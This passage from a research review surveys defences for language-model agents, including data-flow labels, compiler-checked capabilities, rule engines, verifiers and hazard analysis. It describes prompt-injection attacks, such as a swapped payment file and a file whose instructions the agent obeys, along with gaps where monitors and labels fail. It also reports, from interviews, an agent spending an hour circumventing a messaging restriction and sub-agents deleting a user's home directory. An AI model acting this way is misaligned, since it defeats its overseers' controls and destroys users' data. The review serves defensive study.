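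The paper's own agent, Randori, completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 while its checks were always on. A feature called endorsement is part of the reason. When the model writes its program, before it has seen any outside data, it can declare that a particular untrusted value may be used for a sensitive action. Without endorsement, Randori's success rate with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 63%.

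*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will fail fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. Better models may prevent the failures caused by clumsy programs, but two different models completed exactly the same share of tasks with the checks on, which suggests that the checks themselves made many of the tasks impossible. TypeGuard, a similar system written in Haskell, had the same problem. It completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its checks off but only 8 with them on, and its developers concluded that many of the tasks involve data flows that no secure rule would allow.

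*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Fewer than 7% of attacks succeeded against either defence, compared with about half of AgentDojo's standard attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), however, CaMeL was significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add warnings to the prompt.

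### Capabilities that a compiler checks

CaMeL and FIDES follow data while the agent runs, whereas TACIT, the system presented in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), checks the agent's code before it runs. The agent writes short programs in Scala, and a program runs only if the compiler accepts it. TACIT uses capabilities, which are program values that grant access to something, such as a folder or a website. Code must be given capabilities because it cannot create them, and the code's type records which ones it uses.

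Capabilities can apply the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs. Suppose the disk agent receives a capability for a folder that contains A and C but not B. It cannot delete B or overwrite it with an empty file, because the library refuses every operation on a path outside the folder. An agent can also lend a helper some of its capabilities, and the compiler rejects helper code that uses any others.

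TACIT protects secret data by wrapping it. A program may apply a function to a wrapped file only if the function is pure, meaning it calculates a result and does nothing else. The result is also wrapped. So the agent can count the words in a medical file, but the compiler rejects a function that copies the text into a log. If the agent needs a summary, it can pass the file to a separate trusted model, and the summary comes back wrapped. When the agent prints the summary, the user sees the text and the agent sees only asterisks.

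Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of passwords and other secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 hidden attacks and added 11 requests in which the user tried to obtain the secrets, some by posing as an administrator. With wrapped data, no secret reached the agent's output in any of the 131 trials with either model. Without wrapping, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all the hidden attacks but gave in to 2 of the 11 malicious requests, while MiniMax M2.5 gave in to 8 malicious requests and 3 hidden attacks. The result with wrapped data is stronger evidence about the compiler and the library than about the models, since a leak would have required a fault in one of those.

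Writing typed programs did not make the agents much worse at their tasks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a benchmark of real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. In the customer service tests, the compiler returned fewer than 8% of the programs for correction, and each compilation took less than a second. The main drawback is the code needed in advance, which is about 1,000 lines of Scala for the shared library and a few hundred more each for the airline and the shop.

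The guarantee does not cover other programs that the agent's code starts. If TACIT allows the agent to run a general shell command, that command can delete B even if the compiler has checked the code around it. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections that a process can use. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control in the shell itself. *LACUNA* (2026) applies compiler checks to programs that call a model while they run, and accepts the model's code only if it would compile at the exact place where the program will use it.

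### Why following data can do more than checking actions

If an agent is allowed to read a private file and send email, a monitor that judges each action separately cannot stop it from leaking the file. A sandbox doesn't help either, because it permits both actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that network restrictions have the same weakness, because an attacker can get any agent that is allowed to send email to put the data into a plausible-looking message.

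Schneider's two-state automaton prevents the leak but also blocks unrelated messages. Labels are more precise because they stay with the data. When the agent calls the email tool, the check can detect whether the message was built from the private file.

The strength of this guarantee depends on which information flows a system tracks. FIDES does not stop the disk agent from revealing a medical test result through the order in which it deletes files. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because preventing indirect flows would require forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has read a secret. In TACIT, the agent cannot use a wrapped result to decide which file to delete first, because a pure function cannot delete anything and the agent has no permission to unwrap the result. A program could still leak a little information by taking longer when the result is positive, and Odersky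 and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this.

CaMeL tracks decisions that depend on secrets, but *The LLMbda Calculus* found gaps in this tracking. In a simplified version of its example, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false if the account balance is low, and sends an email if it is still true. When the balance is high, the program skips the second step, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret and allows the email. The recipient can then infer that the balance is high. Such errors are easy to miss in testing, which is a good reason to prove a noninterference theorem about the interpreter that runs the agent, as the paper does.

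### Harm that the labels do not prevent

If the disk's owner asks for more space, CaMeL's privileged model may write a program that deletes B. The request is trusted and no outside data is involved, so the labels give no grounds for blocking the deletion. Labels stop outsiders from steering the agent, but not the agent's own bad choices. B is safe only if someone also adds the backup rule to the delete tool's checks or denies the agent access to B.

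A user can also let an outsider make a decision without meaning to. Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked it to pay a bill using the details in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels could block this only if the agent ignored payment details from every such file, which would also prevent it from paying genuine bills. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind.

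Labels can also be wrong. A developer may mark a shared folder as trusted when strangers can write to it. The software may also lose a label, as CaMeL's interpreter did when a program inserted untrusted text into a longer string and the interpreter treated the result as trusted. Even a check that works correctly will then approve the attacker's data. The problem grows when agents pass data to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* studies attacks that start in a database and spread from one agent to the next.

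Tasks are hardest when the plan itself has to depend on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues put 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, 43% of its Slack tasks and 5% of its workspace tasks in this group. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. CaMeL's privileged model solved this by writing a loop that carried out each instruction in the file, with a separate branch for every tool. This let whoever wrote the file control the agent's actions again, and two attacks succeeded when the label checks were off.

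A designer can allow such tasks by releasing a single bit of information, endorsing particular values in advance, or asking the user to confirm each sensitive step. TypeGuard's developers suggest asking the user, but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of confirmation requests and that attackers can talk them into agreeing. Confirmation therefore works best when an agent asks rarely and shows exactly what it is about to do.

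## How well added checks work in language-model agents

CaMeL and TACIT protect data only if developers build the agent around them. A developer who already has a working agent usually wants to add a rule without rebuilding it. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules and software that attaches them to an existing agent.

### Attaching a rule to a finished agent

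An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The backup rule could look like this:

```
rule @protect_files
trigger DeleteFile
check !has_backup
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is an attempt to delete a file. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition holds if the file has no backup. Somebody has to write has_backup as an ordinary Python function that checks the backup log. When the condition holds, AgentSpec carries out the response, which can be to end the run, ask the user, perform a preset action, or tell the model which rule it broke and let it choose another action. A preset action could copy B to tape before the deletion, much as an edit automaton would.

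Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec for LangChain, a widely used toolkit in which an agent repeatedly plans an action, carries it out and reads the result. AgentSpec intercepts the function that runs each round, so it can apply rules before an action, after the result comes back, and when the agent declares it has finished. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model or change the agent's core logic.

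### AgentSpec's tests

The largest test gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent refused 328 and wrote a program for each of the other 422. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of these programs. They flagged none in two categories, because the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for, and about 91% of the programs in the other categories. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 17% of them harmless.

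In a simulated household, an agent without rules carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A simulated self-driving car obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken them or become stuck.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test sets. The results therefore show that the language can express the rules and the software applies them, but not that a developer would have thought of them beforehand. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, its rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule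 against spills that banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

Evaluating a condition took one to three milliseconds, not counting the time a user needs to answer a question, while a typical run of the agent took 10 to 25 seconds. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at moderate risk of bias, grouping it with other single studies that use curated benchmarks and have not been independently replicated.

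### A language model as the checker

A log can show definitively whether has_backup is true. Many customer-service rules can't be checked that way, so developers often ask a language model to judge whether an action complies. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *The Verifier Tax* using τ-bench, where an agent with access to a company's database deals with a simulated customer. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times each with every combination of two small open models and three designs, 2,970 runs in all.

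In the simplest design, the model calls tools directly. In the other two, the same model plays three roles under different prompts: a planner proposes the next step, an actor turns it into a tool call, and a verifier approves or rejects the call. The verifier has general guidelines in one of these designs and the company's explicit rules in the other. After a rejection, the actor reads the verifier's criticism and tries again, but after three rejections in a row, the last proposal goes ahead anyway.

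A task counts as complete if the database ends in the right state. It counts as safely complete only if the agent also verified the customer's identity, got confirmation before irreversible changes and never made up an identifier. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the percentage completed safely.

| Model and setting | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with company rules |
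|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

The rate of safe completion was between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier and stayed below 5% in all but one case with a verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rates. In the airline tasks, the verifier helped GLM-4-9B a little.

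Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions. That figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B in retail, where the model made up customer or order identifiers in 93.7% of all runs. Both figures can be true partly because the verifier had instructions to approve every tool that searches for a customer, since the agent needs those searches to establish who the customer is. A search based on invented details would therefore pass.

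The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the simplest design. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from about 32,500 tokens per run to about 90,100 when the verifier had the company's rules. Planning accounts for some of the increase, but no design had a planner without a verifier, so planning's share can't be separated from the verifier's.

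Sah and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover from a rejection. After what they class as policy rejections, agents completed between 6% and 26% of tasks. However, each rate is within about four percentage points of the agent's overall completion rate in the same setting. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. Most failures after a rejection therefore seem to have occurred because the tasks were hard for these models. Recovering safely may be harder, but the evidence is thin. In retail, GPT-OSS-20B had only three rejections on safety grounds, none of which led to success.

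Letting the last proposal through after three rejections made little difference, because it happened in only 28 runs and only one of those completed its task. Using one model for every role is a more serious limitation, since a verifier is likely to miss the same errors as the actor. Sah and colleagues suggest pairing a small actor with a larger verifier and note that much larger models may recover differently.

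### Checks written as ordinary code

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used short programs, rather than a language model, as checks. They worked with the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In these tasks, the booking tools carry out any well-formed command, even one that the airline's rules forbid. For example, if an agent cancels a ticket that does not qualify for cancellation, the tool reports success. In 78% of the failures observed with GPT-4o mini, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

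Each check reads the proposed command and the current database, then allows the command or rejects it with a reason. To measure precision, the researchers counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the action.

| What the check blocks | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a booking that does not qualify | 161 | 161 |
| Changing a record the agent has not read | 90 | 70 |
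| Charging wrongly for bags or removing them | 42 | 2 |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

With all four checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. With 15 new random seeds on the same tasks, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. For GPT-5.2, a stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. But the researchers did not repeat that experiment, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

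Almost all of the benefit came from the cancellation check. In tests that included a fifth check, removing the cancellation check lowered the success rate slightly, while removing any of the others raised it slightly. The passenger check was right every time but did not seem to help the agent complete tasks. It may still be worth having if the airline cares about that rule for its own sake.

The cancellation check was most useful in a task where the customer lied to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the check handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without it did so at most once in 16. The check reads the booking record, so the customer's false claims don't affect it. In another task, a check repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted alternative.

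Checks added little where the tools already enforced their own rules. On eight retail tasks with such tools, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the checks, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a bug that blocked corrected commands the tool would have accepted.

The checks were developed and tested on the same 50 tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The study also did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. If a check crashes, the software lets the command through. This avoids unnecessary blocks, but it is the wrong default when the command could destroy a file that nobody can replace.

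### Why the two studies differ

The headline figures measure different things because Sah and colleagues check the whole trace for violations, while Reddy and colleagues check only the final database. An agent that cancels an eligible booking without asking the customer to confirm passes the database check but fails the trace check. GPT-4o mini's 42% on the database check is therefore not a rate of safe completion, and it could be much lower under Sah and colleagues' audit.

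The results also differ when completion is judged only by the final database. Reddy and colleagues' checks raised completion by 12 points, while Sah and colleagues' verifier hardly changed it. Much of the difference probably comes from the rules that the checks enforced. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to complete the task. But the database can still be correct after the agent skips an identity check, and blocking that violation then doesn't change the completion rate.

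The cancellation check also looks up facts and applies a fixed rule, whereas the verifier makes a judgment and can make the same mistake as the actor. The studies used different models and benchmark versions, and neither ran both kinds of check on the same agent, so they don't show how much each difference contributed to the results.

### False alarms and stale information

A check can also be wrong because the world changes after the agent looks at it. Suppose the disk agent reads that A has a backup and decides to delete A, but another program edits the log entry for A first. The deletion is still safe if the edit only adds a comment, but not if it records that somebody has erased the backup.

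*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared checks for actions based on possibly outdated information, using 16 database operations. One check blocks an action if anything in the system has changed since the agent looked. It blocked the action in every case where the change was harmless. Another blocks an action only if the relevant record has changed, and it blocked 80% of those harmless cases. A third tests the actual safety conditions, and it blocked none. Across all the scripted cases, the three checks allowed safe completion in 29%, 38% and 74% respectively.

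None of these checks allowed an unsafe action that its designers had planned for. But when Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the safety conditions did not cover, the condition-based check missed all five. The other two caught three of them, because they react to changes regardless of why those changes matter. The condition-based check therefore raises fewer false alarms but depends on a complete list of conditions.

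The timing of the check also matters. When a program checked the conditions and then issued the command separately, the check gave no protection against changes made between the two steps. With random timing, such changes went undetected in at most 0.2% of attempts. Combining the check and the action in a single database command prevented this for conditions stored in the same record. If the backup log is in a separate table, the delete tool must also stop other programs from changing the log until the deletion is finished.

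The information in a refusal message affects what the agent tries next. Four small models repeated an unsafe action after 48% of blocks when they were told only that the record had changed and given a possibly outdated copy. When they were told which condition had failed and its current value, they repeated it after 1.6% of blocks. Reddy and colleagues' checks also gave reasons, so some of the gain they found may come from the explanations rather than the blocks.

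General-purpose monitors can produce far more false alarms than checks on specific conditions. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which such monitors flagged 70% of successful attacks on AgentDojo, but also 29% of harmless runs. If one run in a thousand were an attack, only about one alarm in 400 would be real.

### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims in the literature with GRADE, a scale from medicine for rating how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. Two claims received "moderate" and the other seven received "very low", the lowest grade. Those seven include the claim that run-time enforcement achieves perfect compliance in closed settings and the finding from *The Verifier Tax*. The grades are also somewhat generous, because Dantas and colleagues started each claim at "high", while GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low".

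In every setting Sah and colleagues report, safe completion was equal or higher with a verifier than without one. These figures do not support their second claim as worded, that enforcement reduces safe completion. They do support the claim that a high interception rate is little indication of how many tasks an agent completes safely.

Other systems in the review have large reported benefits, each based on a single study. ProbGuard uses past runs to estimate how likely an agent is to violate a constraint, so it can intervene early. It reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% in household agents, which still completed 80% of their tasks. LlamaFirewall, a set of filters that Meta uses in production, cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%. The review compared the overhead of six enforcement systems, but gave a figure in milliseconds only for AgentSpec.

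### What builders of agents report

Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed another 80 for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). Some interviewees said that their teams were reluctant to add safeguards that might reduce performance, even when they knew the risks. One described running "with our eyes closed" to save time and fixing things only after they went wrong.

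Interviewees also described serious failures. In one, an agent worked for nearly an hour to get around a restriction on sending messages. In another, a large group of sub-agents lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. In the survey, 80.8% of respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk constraints below the level of the prompt, for example by intercepting tool calls, limiting access rights or requiring a person's approval. This figure reflects opinion and does not measure how well such controls work.

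Builders also reported that code written to compensate for a weak model can hold back a stronger one. Lyu and colleagues recommend keeping such code separate from the parts that will remain useful. A rule like "never delete a file that has no backup" belongs with those lasting parts because it protects the owner's data however capable the model is, but a check that exists only because an older model confused file names might not belong there. The interviewees' accounts may not be typical, since most worked at large technology companies and all built the kind of system they described.

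### A fair test of built-in and added safety

A fair comparison would use one model, one set of tools and tasks, and one precisely stated rule. For the disk agent, one version would have the rule in its decision-making, through training or a planner, another would have only a check on its commands, and a third would have both. Two more versions would serve as baselines, one with no rule and one with the rule only in its prompt.

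Each version with the rule would need the same access to the backup log, the same limit on tokens and steps, and the same explanation when an action is not allowed. Otherwise one version might do better because it had better information, not because its constraint was in a better place. The designers would have to finish the rule and the check before seeing the test tasks. The results should separate safe completion, unsafe completion and harmless failure, because an agent that refuses everything does no damage but also completes no tasks.

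The test should also include changes that expose the weaknesses of each approach. Locking file A or raising the reward for free space tests whether a built-in preference still holds. Adding a command that can overwrite files tests whether an external check covers every way of causing the same harm.

The experiments with AgentSpec, the language-model verifier and the airline checks each compared agents with and without added checks. None compared added checks with built-in constraints. The closest result in Dantas and colleagues' review is for Agent-C, the system from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, which applies rules while the model is still writing a tool call. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. The review gives no figures for an external check that enforces the same rules on the same agent.

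Outside language models, Krasowski and colleagues compared action masking with action replacement, using the same learning algorithms and tasks for both. But their test relied on a verified model of the physical system, and a customer-service agent has no such model.

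## From hazards to formal constraints

AgentSpec's rules worked well partly because its developers wrote them from the test sets' descriptions of the risks. A designer who has only a task and a list of tools must first find out what could go wrong. Engineers in aviation and the car industry often do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook*. The analyst starts from outcomes that people want to avoid and works back to constraints on the parts of the system.

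### From losses to constraints

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps. In the first, the analyst lists losses and hazards. The Finnish research institute VTT describes a hazard as a state that precedes a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. For the disk agent, one loss would be that the owner cannot produce tax records when the tax office asks for them. The hazard is that a file the owner needs has no readable copy.

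The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. The owner instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the file system, and the agent learns about copies from the backup log.

In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard in some context. This can happen in four ways.

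| What goes wrong | Example on the disk |
|---|---|
| Somebody gives the command | The agent deletes B, which has no backup |
| Nobody gives the command | The disk fills up and a program cannot save the owner's work |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent deletes A before its backup has finished |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent stops copying B to tape halfway through |

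Reversing an unsafe control action gives a constraint, such as "the agent must not delete a file that has no backup". The second row also gives a constraint, but a monitor cannot enforce it by blocking commands.

The fourth step is to work out why a controller might give an unsafe command. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded during descent. The vibration set off the touchdown signal, so the computer's model showed the craft on the ground, and the computer disabled the thrusters. The craft was still 40 metres up, according to a presentation published by INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers.

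The disk agent could make a similar mistake if somebody erased a tape without updating the log. The agent would then delete A while obeying its rule as far as it could tell. Preventing this requires a constraint that whoever erases a tape must update the log first. One unsafe control action can therefore lead to constraints on several parts of the system. Analysts can trace each constraint back to a hazard and a loss, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes. This helps later designers judge whether they still need the constraint.

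### A calendar agent

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent can list events, update an event and send email. In their example, a user's new appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then reveals details of the appointment in its email to colleagues. There is no attacker, and every tool works as intended.

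Doshi and colleagues start with the people the agent affects, including those who never use it. They list what each person values, count harm to any of those things as a loss, and look for behaviour that could cause it. For the losses that matter enough, they write requirements and then specifications precise enough for a program to check.

| Step | The user | Other people at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
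| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential event details, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | The agent promptly notifies everyone of a change |
| Specification | Event details, and anything derived from them, are private to people not attending. No email contains data that is private to its recipient | Directly after each update, the agent sends one email to every attendee |

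The first specification is an information-flow rule and the second is a rule about the order of actions. Each replaces a vague word with a precise one, which slightly changes the meaning. For example, if the user writes "moved because of a hospital visit" in the description of the work meeting, the specification lets Bob read it because he is attending, even though the requirement forbids giving such personal reasons without permission.

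The two specifications can also conflict. The agent moved the meeting because of the private appointment, so on a strict reading the new time is derived from private data and Bob must not learn it. But the other specification requires the agent to tell him. Doshi and colleagues let users confirm privacy labels. The user's agreement to 3pm could count as permission to share the time, but a designer has to decide that it does.

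They sort the rules for enforcement into four groups. A blocklist forbids certain actions, a mustlist requires others, an allowlist permits safe ones without asking, and a confirmation list covers cases the user must decide. They mention a cautious option, which is to block all email once the agent has listed the user's events. This protects privacy, but an agent that has to list events to find a clash could then never send the notification the mustlist requires.

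A program can apply these rules only if it knows which data is private and what each tool can do. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which such descriptions are minimal and optional. Doshi and colleagues propose making three kinds of label compulsory:

- Capabilities record whether a tool can read, write or execute.
- Confidentiality records whether data is sensitive.
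- Trust level records whether a tool's output is verified or untrusted.

With these labels, a program can block any flow of private data to a tool that writes outside the organisation. If a label is "unsure", the program asks the user. Because suppliers can get labels wrong, Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies use trusted vendors or require certification.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model in Alloy, a language whose analysis program searches every trace up to a chosen length. Without the rules, the program quickly found traces in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found no violations, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. The result applies only to the model and to traces within the length limit. They had not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's tool calls.

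### Security constraints and anti-goals

Two older methods from requirements engineering also introduce protection before anyone chooses a mechanism. Secure Tropos, which Haralambos Mouratidis and Paolo Giorgini developed in the 2000s, extends Tropos, which models an organisation as actors who depend on one another to achieve their goals. Secure Tropos adds the security constraint as a separate concept that restricts how an actor may pursue a goal. For example, the user depends on the calendar agent to resolve clashes, on the condition that it keeps appointments private. The designer later adds goals and tasks that satisfy the constraint and links them to mechanisms such as access control.

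The constraint is therefore primitive in the specification, much as dont-disturb is in Weld and Etzioni's planner, but a mechanism entirely outside the agent may enforce it. This separation lets a designer replace the mechanism without losing the reason for it.

In a method Axel van Lamsweerde published in 2004, the analyst negates a security goal to get an anti-goal, such as "an outsider learns the user's appointments", then asks which attackers would want this and how they could achieve it. The analyst keeps breaking the anti-goal down until each part is either something an attacker can do or a weakness in the system. One branch might end with an invitation containing instructions for the agent to email the whole calendar to a stranger. The analyst uses each branch to find a countermeasure, which becomes a new requirement.

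Anti-goals are good for finding deliberate attacks, but an analyst looking only for attackers could miss the leak of the medical appointment to Bob, which nobody intended. Van Lamsweerde also worked on a companion method for accidental obstacles to a goal. STPA covers both attacks and accidents because it starts from the loss. Secure Tropos lets designers record constraints, but they may still need one of the other methods to discover which ones they need.

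### The order of protective measures

Once designers know the hazards, the international standard for machine safety, ISO 12100, gives an order of preference for dealing with them. Designers should first remove hazards or reduce risks through the design itself, then add guards and other protective devices against the remaining risks, and finally warn users about whatever is left. For example, removing a sharp edge is better than covering it with a guard, and a guard is better than a warning label. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) likewise counts eliminating hazards among the most effective approaches, and gives the example of replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one.

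European law requires manufacturers to follow the same order. The requirement is in the Machinery Directive of 2006 and in the new Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027. ISO 12100 is voluntary, but its European version is a harmonised standard, so authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. These laws apply to machinery and related products, so the order is a guide and not a legal duty for an agent that only sends email or deletes files.

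For the disk agent, the first choice would be storage that keeps every deleted file for a month, or credentials that give no access to B. The check on the delete command is a guard, and "do not delete files without backups" in the prompt is closer to a warning label. The order favours building safety into the whole system, though not necessarily into the agent's reasoning. Reversible deletion removes the hazard, while an agent that prefers to preserve data can still destroy B if that preference fails.

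### Safety as a property of the whole system

Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014), that safety is "a system property, not a component property". She told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because the problem is in the design and the interactions between components. The spacecraft is one example. Another is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software killed patients. The same software had caused no harm in an earlier machine, the Therac-20, which had hardware interlocks to prevent an overdose.

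If this is right, a constraint on one agent cannot guarantee safety, however well it works. Suppose one agent clears the disk and another clears the tapes, and each may delete a file only if the other medium has a copy. If file A is on both and the agents check at the same moment, each finds the other copy and deletes its own. Both agents have obeyed their rules, but no copy of A remains. Dantas and colleagues likewise argue that verifying agents one at a time misses failures that arise from their interaction.

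The reply is to state the constraint for the whole system and give each component a share of it. Here, the system-level constraint S is that every needed file always has a readable copy. The backup log can issue one deletion permit per file at a time. Each agent may delete a copy only while it holds the permit, must first check that the other copy exists, and must record the deletion before returning the permit. The second agent to get the permit then finds that the other copy has gone and keeps its own. What the designer has to prove is

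C_log ∧ C_disk ∧ C_tape ∧ E ⇒ S

where each C is one component's share and E contains the assumptions about everything else, such as that the remaining copy stays readable and no third program deletes files.

This is close to what STPA does, so Leveson's argument is compatible with including constraints in agent models, though it is a reason not to treat an agent's share as the whole of S. The proof also has to be redone when somebody adds a component, since a third program that ignores permits makes E false. That is a serious limitation for agents that find and connect to new tools while they run.

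### Which requirements a program can enforce

Hong and colleagues judged that program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements they examined (74%). These figures exclude statements that placed no requirement on the agent's behaviour. The table shows how the share varied between the three agents.

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 | 82% |
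| Car voice assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |

The other 33 fell into four groups: rules about the agent's tone, such as remaining neutral; rules against making up information; rules requiring it to follow a procedure in conversation; and rules that depended on common sense. A designer can sometimes make such a rule enforceable by changing the system. For example, one agent could collect the customer's details and pass them to a second agent that asks about the trip, which guarantees the order of the two stages.

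The medical rules show how much judgment hazard analysis still requires. A language model wrote 50 of the 88 rules directly. For the other 38, Hong and colleagues ran an automated STPA tool with GPT-5, which produced 5,138 candidate requirements. They sampled 205, had a model merge these into 77, sampled 20 of those, split them into single rules, and removed duplicates. Of the 88 rules, 31 were out of scope. Some were impossible with the available tools, and others applied to the whole system, such as a ban on storing personal data permanently. Ten more were enforceable in principle, but the researchers lacked the medical knowledge to write the checks, for instance to list the right dosage units for each drug.

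An automated tool can therefore produce far more candidate rules than a team can review, but it does not determine which losses matter. It can also be wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that a tool for hazard analysis is itself relevant to safety. It applies STPA to such tools, treating the language model, the validation software and the engineer on call as controllers.

Even explicit test cases may not follow a consistent rule. Hong and colleagues tried to work out the rules behind other benchmarks. One benchmark, for sales software, included two almost identical questions about whether a potential customer was "qualified". The agent was supposed to refuse the first as a privacy violation and answer the second. Where the rules were clear, enforcing them in code did not reduce the share of tasks that agents completed.

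### Translating rules into temporal logic

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, wrote safety rules for simulated household robots in temporal logic, where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Some rules forbid a state. A rule against running a microwave with metal inside is

G ¬(On(microwave) ∧ HasMetal(microwave))

Others concern order, such as turning a stove off again after use:

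G (On(stove) → F ¬On(stove))

The microwave rule is a safety property, while the stove rule is a liveness property, so a robot can leave the stove on for a week and still satisfy it. A ten-minute deadline would make the stove rule more useful, but Zhan and colleagues left out timed rules because current household simulators do not keep time accurately enough.

They asked language models to translate rules from English and tested whether each formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula. A grammatical translation can still be wrong. For example, F ¬On(stove) alone is true as soon as the stove is off once, even if the robot later turns it on and leaves it burning. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made no grammatical errors, but only 71.4% and 76.4% of their formulas were equivalent to the reference. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best at 84.5%, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 reached 82.1%, so newer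 models were not consistently better. Some mismatches may be harmless, since a formula that is stricter than the reference also counts as wrong.

Models that translated the rules more accurately also tended to write safer plans. Plans that passed could still go wrong in execution, for example when a robot put a phone where it could get wet, because the plan did not specify exact positions. Zhan and colleagues therefore also checked a sample of simulated runs against the formulas, which could detect violations but not guarantee that there were none. This check was still much more informative than asking a language model to judge the runs, since Claude Opus 4.7 failed to identify the hazard in nearly 83% of the unsafe ones.

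### Translating tasks into a planning language

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. They cite a finding that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were semantically correct. The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for classical planners. A model receives a description of some blocks, for instance, and writes a file with the starting state and the goal. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were grammatical and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model, a version of Gemma 2 trained for the task, reached 34.2%. Many errors came from adding object types that the planning domain did not use.

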